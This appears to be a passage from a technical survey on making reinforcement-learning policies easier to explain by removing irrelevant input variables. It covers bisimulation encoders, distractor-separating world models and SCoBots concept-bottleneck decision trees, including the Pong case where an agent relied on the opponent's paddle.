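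The top-ranked variables for completing two jobs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. Cutting their connections reduced the probability of completing both jobs from 1 to 0.25, as if the taxi were choosing among the four possible destinations at random. The top variables for completing one job were fuel, the destination's x-coordinate and the number of jobs done, and cutting their connections reduced the probability to zero.

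These results show that the network depends on the top-ranked variables as a group. Cutting low-ranked variables as well would show whether the ranking separates used variables from unused ones. The one-job graph used only 12 states, so a few could have strongly affected the correlations. The first passenger's destination is the same in every game, so a policy could complete that job without observing it. Cutting a constant input can still disrupt a network that relies on its fixed contribution.

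## Does removing irrelevant variables make a policy easier to explain?

Most explanation methods start from a trained policy and have to account for whatever it has learned to respond to. Researchers can also try to remove irrelevant variables before the policy learns to use them. If the lamp in the corridor has no effect on the policy's input, it can't affect the policy's actions, so a faithful explanation doesn't need to include it.

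Researchers can remove irrelevant variables by training a network to compress the observation into a representation that leaves them out, or by giving the policy a short list of inputs that people can read. They have tested both methods mainly by measuring return, so there is much less evidence on whether either makes policies easier to explain.

### Grouping situations that lead to the same rewards

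Many of the learned representations rely on bisimulation, which groups situations that an agent has no need to tell apart. In the definition used by Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, a grouping is a bisimulation if any two situations s₁ and s₂ in the same group satisfy, for every action a and every group G,

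R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a)

where P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next situation belongs to G. These are the two conditions for ignoring a variable, applied to groups. In the corridor, the robot's situation in cell 2 belongs in the same group whether the lamp is red or green. Wet and dry floors need separate groups, because moving right from cell 2 leads to different cells.

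Putting every situation in its own group also satisfies the definition, so the useful bisimulation is the one with the fewest groups. But it can still keep variables the policy doesn't need. For example, the bonus signal changes the reward, so situations with different bonuses go in different groups even though the best action is the same.

Exact groups are impractical when variables are continuous, because a tiny difference in reward would separate two situations. Researchers therefore use a distance:

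d(s₁, s₂) = max_a [ (1 − c) |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c W₁(P(· | s₁, a), P(· | s₂, a)) ]

The constant c is at least 0 and less than 1. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution over next situations into the other. With c = 0.9, the distance is 0 between the red and green versions of cell 2 and about 1.6 between the wet and dry versions.

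Zhang and colleagues train an encoder, a network that turns each observation into a list of numbers z, so that distances between these lists match this kind of distance. For pairs of observations from the agent's experience, the encoder minimises

( ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂(P̂(· | z₁, a₁), P̂(· | z₂, a₂)) )²

P̂ is a learned model that predicts what happens next, and W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for the normal distributions P̂ predicts. The formula uses the actions the agent took instead of the maximum over all actions. This makes training feasible, but it also makes the distance depend on the current policy. For example, if the robot goes right under a green lamp and left under a red one, the rewards differ, which encourages the encoder to retain the lamp's color.

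*Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (Bertran, Talbott and colleagues, 2022) also shows that the method can mistakenly estimate a positive distance between a situation and itself. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between an action that earns 0 and one that earns 1. Two independent draws differ in reward half the time, so the average difference is 0.5 when it should be zero. The paper corrects this by using the same random numbers for both draws.

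Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with natural videos playing behind them, and on a highway where the clouds, weather and time of day varied. They found it much more robust to distractors than methods based on reconstructing images, but they did not evaluate explanations of the policies.

### A second model for everything else

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* that reward alone is too weak a signal to learn from. For example, the position of a walking humanoid's centre of mass may be enough to predict its reward, but choosing its next movement may require its full pose. Reconstructing the image, on the other hand, captures too much. They trained Dreamer, which learns a world model by reconstruction, to make a simulated cheetah run. The size of the model hardly mattered on a plain background. On a complex background, the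 agent did much worse but improved as the model grew, which suggests that the background was taking up the model's capacity.

Their method keeps reconstruction but divides the work between two models:

1. The task model has to predict the reward.
2. A separate predictor tries to work out the reward from the distractor model's features, and training pushes the distractor model to make it fail.
3. The two models reconstruct the image together. Each draws its own version, and a learned mask M combines them as ô = ô⁺ ⊙ M + ô⁻ ⊙ (1 − M), where ô⁺ comes from the task model and ô⁻ from the distractor model.
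4. The distractor model also has to reconstruct the whole image by itself. Otherwise it could learn nothing and leave the task model to store everything.

The policy receives only the task model's features. In one test, the agent had to move a blue block to a red goal among similar-looking objects. Dreamer mistook a yellow distractor for the block, while the task model's picture isolated the block and the goal.

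These pictures are a kind of explanation because they show what information the policy receives, but they don't show which parts of that information the policy uses. Fu and colleagues evaluated the policies by their return.

The method also assumes that the irrelevant features contain no information about reward. The timer in Sonic breaks this assumption because it indicates how far the agent has progressed. The second step would tend to force such a feature out of the distractor model, and the task model would then have to store it. Separating features by whether they predict reward can therefore keep a spurious feature in the policy's input.

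### Four kinds of variable

Later methods also separate variables by whether the agent's actions control them. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, give the example of driving a car:

| | Affects reward | Does not affect reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled by the agent's actions | The car's speed and position | Music playing in the car |
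| Not controlled by them | Other vehicles and the weather | Distant scenery |

An earlier method, Denoised MDP, gives the policy only the variables that affect reward and that the agent can control (top left). According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), it therefore tends to overlook variables that affect reward but that the agent can't control. Liu and colleagues object that a driver has to adapt to the weather, and they prove that the policy needs both groups of variables that affect reward (the left-hand column). *CF-JEPA* (2026), which learns without any reward data, also uses only the controllable part. According to the paper, this works for background pixels and noise but cannot capture things that directly interfere with the task, such as an object blocking the view.

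If two different splits fit the data equally well, a label such as "irrelevant" may reflect an accident of training. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each of the four groups is identifiable up to an invertible transformation. Each group then contains the right information, though possibly in scrambled form. Instead of a car's position p and speed v, for example, a group might store p + v and p − v. The theorem can justify saying that the policy receives no information about the scenery, but it doesn't establish what the individual numbers mean.

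Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, reply that control doesn't require the finer split, which rests on independence assumptions that real tasks may violate. They prove that a representation is sufficient if it preserves the rewards and the way the state changes, and contains nothing redundant. Such a representation separates the state from the noise without dividing the state further. Someone explaining the policy might still want the finer split, for instance to find out whether a car braked because of its own speed or because of the rain.

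More recent results concern the data needed to recover the state. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves that a model can recover the state up to a rotation or reflection if every true direction of the state is more predictable than any nonlinear alternative. If the actions in the data also vary enough in each state, the model can recover how the state responds to them. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a model could recover the state of a simulated arm from data that covered the arm's positions evenly, but not from data produced by a policy pursuing a goal, which kept the arm within a small range of positions. Reinforcement learning normally produces this narrower kind of data. An agent with fixed habits may therefore generate data from which a model can't separate the variables the agent has confounded.

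### Variational bisimulation

In the most recent work, researchers have begun to examine what the representations contain, as well as how well the agents perform. The method in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, called VIBES, learns a representation s_t that maximises the sum over time of

log p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log q(s_t | full history) + log p(r_t | s_t, a_t)

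The first term measures how well the previous representation predicts the next one. The second measures how well a rival network predicts it from everything the agent has seen and done. If the representation has discarded information needed for this prediction, the rival predicts better and the total falls. The third term increases as reward predictions become more accurate.

The researchers prove that the best solutions are bisimulations when perfect prediction is possible, but their own encoder can't predict perfectly because it has built-in noise. They also point out that their theorems don't imply that the encoder discards distractors, because an encoder that kept everything would also score well. The limited capacity of the representation pushes the encoder to discard information.

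The researchers tested VIBES on six robot control tasks with background videos, changing robot colours and a moving camera. Its average return was 701, compared with 599 for the best earlier method, 277 for DreamerV3 and 68 for the method of Zhang and colleagues. Replacing the new objective with image reconstruction in the same architecture reduced the return to 417. The biggest gain was in a task where an arm reaches for a randomly placed goal. They suggest that other methods neglect the goal because the agent's actions don't move it.

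They also tested whether frames with similar representations tended to share a background. For each frame of a cube-lifting task, they found the five frames from other episodes with the closest representations. With VIBES, 8.0% of these had the same background scene as the original frame, compared with 40.9% with DreamerV3. If the background had no effect, the figure would be about 1.1%. VIBES therefore greatly reduces the influence of the background but doesn't eliminate it, and a policy that uses the representation could still respond to what remains.

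In the reaching task, the frames with the closest encodings sometimes showed the same arrangement of arm and goal rotated to a different angle. Rotating both together doesn't change which movements are best, and the encoder had apparently discarded the absolute angle. This makes the representation more compact, but someone looking for a number that stands for the arm's angle might not find one. The researchers did not test whether the policy was easier to explain.

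### Masking the image before encoding it

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) modifies DreamerV3 to filter the image before encoding it. A small network divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid and gives each cell a weight between 0 and 1, based on the agent's previous internal state. DreamerV3 then encodes and reconstructs only the weighted image. A sparsity penalty favours low weights. To prevent the network from hiding everything, the training objective also requires the model to infer the agent's last action from the change between successive frames.

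In six control tasks with distracting backgrounds, the average return was 490.2 with TaskSense and 397.0 with DreamerV3. On plain backgrounds, it was 708.4 with TaskSense and 777.3 with DreamerV3, which Islam and Huber describe as a match. But in one plain-background task, making a simulated walker run, the return was only 474.0 with TaskSense, compared with 723.9 with DreamerV3, so TaskSense's mask may be hiding something useful.

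This mask could serve as a built-in explanation because it limits what the agent receives, whereas SSINet adds its masks to a finished policy. Islam and Huber show examples from a running cheetah in which the mask highlights the legs and suppresses the torso and background. They don't measure the mask's accuracy or test whether editing the highlighted areas changes the agent's behaviour. A cell with a low weight can also still affect the agent, because multiplying a pixel by 0.1 makes it fainter without removing the information.

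Islam and Huber acknowledge that the features that reveal an agent's actions aren't always the ones that matter for long-term reward. A stationary goal, for example, likely matters for reward but doesn't reveal actions, since it doesn't change from one frame to the next.

### Separate groups and moving distractors

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) adds the four-way split to a world model that has already been trained. Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's actions, and a reward predictor uses only the two reward-relevant groups. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 1, the split raised the average score from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks. On six versions with a changed background, object or maze, the average rose from 0.246 to 0.307. In four new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random play.

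When the researchers changed only the background, most of the resulting change occurred outside the reward-relevant groups. But the agent plans its actions with a different reward predictor, which can use all four groups, so a feature in an "irrelevant" group could still affect its behaviour. Labelling the groups explains the agent's choices only if the part that makes those choices is limited to the relevant groups.

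In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to systematically varying the amount of irrelevant information. They added zero to eight moving objects to three tasks: navigating two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube with a robot arm. The added objects looked like the real target but had no effect on the task. The model, ConfigWM, receives the image and a written description of the target. Its encoder learns to take the cluttered image and predict the features of the same scene without the added objects.

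With eight distractors, ConfigWM kept an average of 83.8% of its original success rate, while the other models kept 42.0%, even though they had also trained with eight distractors. The researchers trained linear probes to read physical quantities, such as an object's position, from the representation. As the number of distractors rose from zero to eight, the correlation between the probes' estimates and the true values fell by 0.005 for ConfigWM and by an average of 0.497 for the other models.

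Shen and colleagues also gave ConfigWM descriptions of the wrong object. Its success rate fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% of a random policy. This intervention on the agent's input shows that the description determines which object the agent acts on. When they changed the colour named in the description and converted the representation back into an image, the image showed the block of that colour and largely left out the others.

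These tests measure what the representation contains and how well the agent plans with it, but not how explanations of the agent's choices change as distractors are added. ConfigWM also trains on pairs of images with and without the distractors, which makes it much easier to identify what is irrelevant.

### Objects, relations and a tree

Instead of compressing the observation into unnamed numbers, Delfosse and colleagues give the policy inputs that already have names. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, work in three stages:

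1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as type, position, previous position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas turn these into relations, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector chooses an action from the relations. It starts as a small neural network trained with PPO, and the researchers then use VIPER to convert it into a decision tree.

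A reader can see why the agent made a move by following the tree. In one Skiing position, the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. The tree is the policy that plays the game, so this explanation describes the computation that chose the move.

A person can guide the agent by pruning objects, properties, relations or actions before training. In some games, guidance also included an extra reward. These are the average scores on nine Atari games, with a standard deep PPO agent for comparison:

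| Game | SCoBots, no guidance | SCoBots, guided | Deep PPO | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
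| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Readable inputs therefore did not generally lower return, although the deep agents trained for only 20 million frames on a newer and less predictable version of the games. On the older version, deep PPO agents scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. Guidance in Kangaroo and Skiing also included extra rewards, for approaching the captive joey and for skiing quickly towards the flags, so the large gains in those games can't be credited to pruning alone.

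### Taking the opponent out of Pong

The researchers discovered the Pong shortcut through the SCoBots trees. In a tree trained without guidance, they saw that the agent chose its move by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They hid the opponent to confirm this.

The researchers corrected the SCoBots agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects, along with every relation involving the opponent. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. It won points with steep shots that were hard for the opponent to return. Because the new agent never receives the opponent's position, it can't respond to it directly, so that part of the explanation is certain.

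They also gave an agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and report that this agent did not rely on the opponent either. With this approach, the opponent is still part of the agent's input, so only a test can show that the agent ignores it.

Delfosse and colleagues write that too many irrelevant concepts make training harder and the decision tree difficult to inspect. The number of inputs grows quickly when they include relations between objects. Ten objects form 45 pairs, so measuring three kinds of distance for each pair gives 135 inputs. Removing five objects leaves 10 pairs and 30 inputs. Pruning cut average training time from about 12.5 hours to about 7.6 hours.

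The paper does not report how much smaller or easier to follow the trees became, and it did not test whether readers understood them better. The remark is still plausible, since irrelevant inputs give a tree more chances to split on the wrong variable.

The researchers also found that removing redundant inputs can make a readable policy worse. The distance between two objects, for example, adds no information if their positions are already available. Yet when the researchers removed such relations and kept the object properties, the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games. The neural versions were noticeably affected only in Seaquest, because a neural network can compute the distances itself. A tree needs many tests on positions to approximate one test on distance. Keeping some variables that the policy could do without can therefore make the explanation shorter.

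### The costs of removing variables

Someone has to choose the concepts that SCoBots can use. A list of objects doesn't describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, for example, and Delfosse and colleagues say that such games would need other kinds of concept. They propose starting with general relations and revising the list after reading the tree. This works well for unwanted concepts, which appear in the tree, as the opponent's paddle did, but a person would have to infer a missing concept from the agent's mistakes.

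Object detectors also make errors. The main experiments avoided these by reading objects from the console's memory. In a separate test, the researchers hid 5% of the objects and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents with a neural action selector learned about as well as they did without these changes in every game except Kangaroo. The researchers did not report the same test for decision trees. If a detector mistakes a distractor for the ball, the tree's explanation for a move may be "the ball is above", which would correctly describe the rule the tree applied but not what was on the screen.

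Pruning can also remove variables the policy needs. In Boxing, the guided agent scored 69 and the unguided one 97. The guided agent still received the boxers' current positions, but not their previous positions or speeds, which may have made it harder to anticipate movement. A designer can detect such a loss by comparing returns before and after pruning, and then put the variable back. But this won't work for a variable that matters only in untested situations, such as battery charge when every test starts and ends with the battery nearly full.

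Learned representations carry the same risk when the task changes. VIBES discards whatever its one reward doesn't depend on, so it has to relearn the representation if that reward changes. ConfigWM partly avoids this by using a written description to select what to keep from the same image.

A compact representation can still be unreadable. The trees that Qian and Zhao fitted to Ms. Pac-Man agents had only 16 input features, but nobody could say what the features meant. Probes and reconstructed images can at least show what information a representation contains.

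Even an unreadable representation can make it easier to check that a policy ignores the lamp. If a researcher changes the lamp in many observations and the representation never changes, the lamp can't have affected the policy's choices in any of them, so the researcher doesn't need to examine the policy itself.
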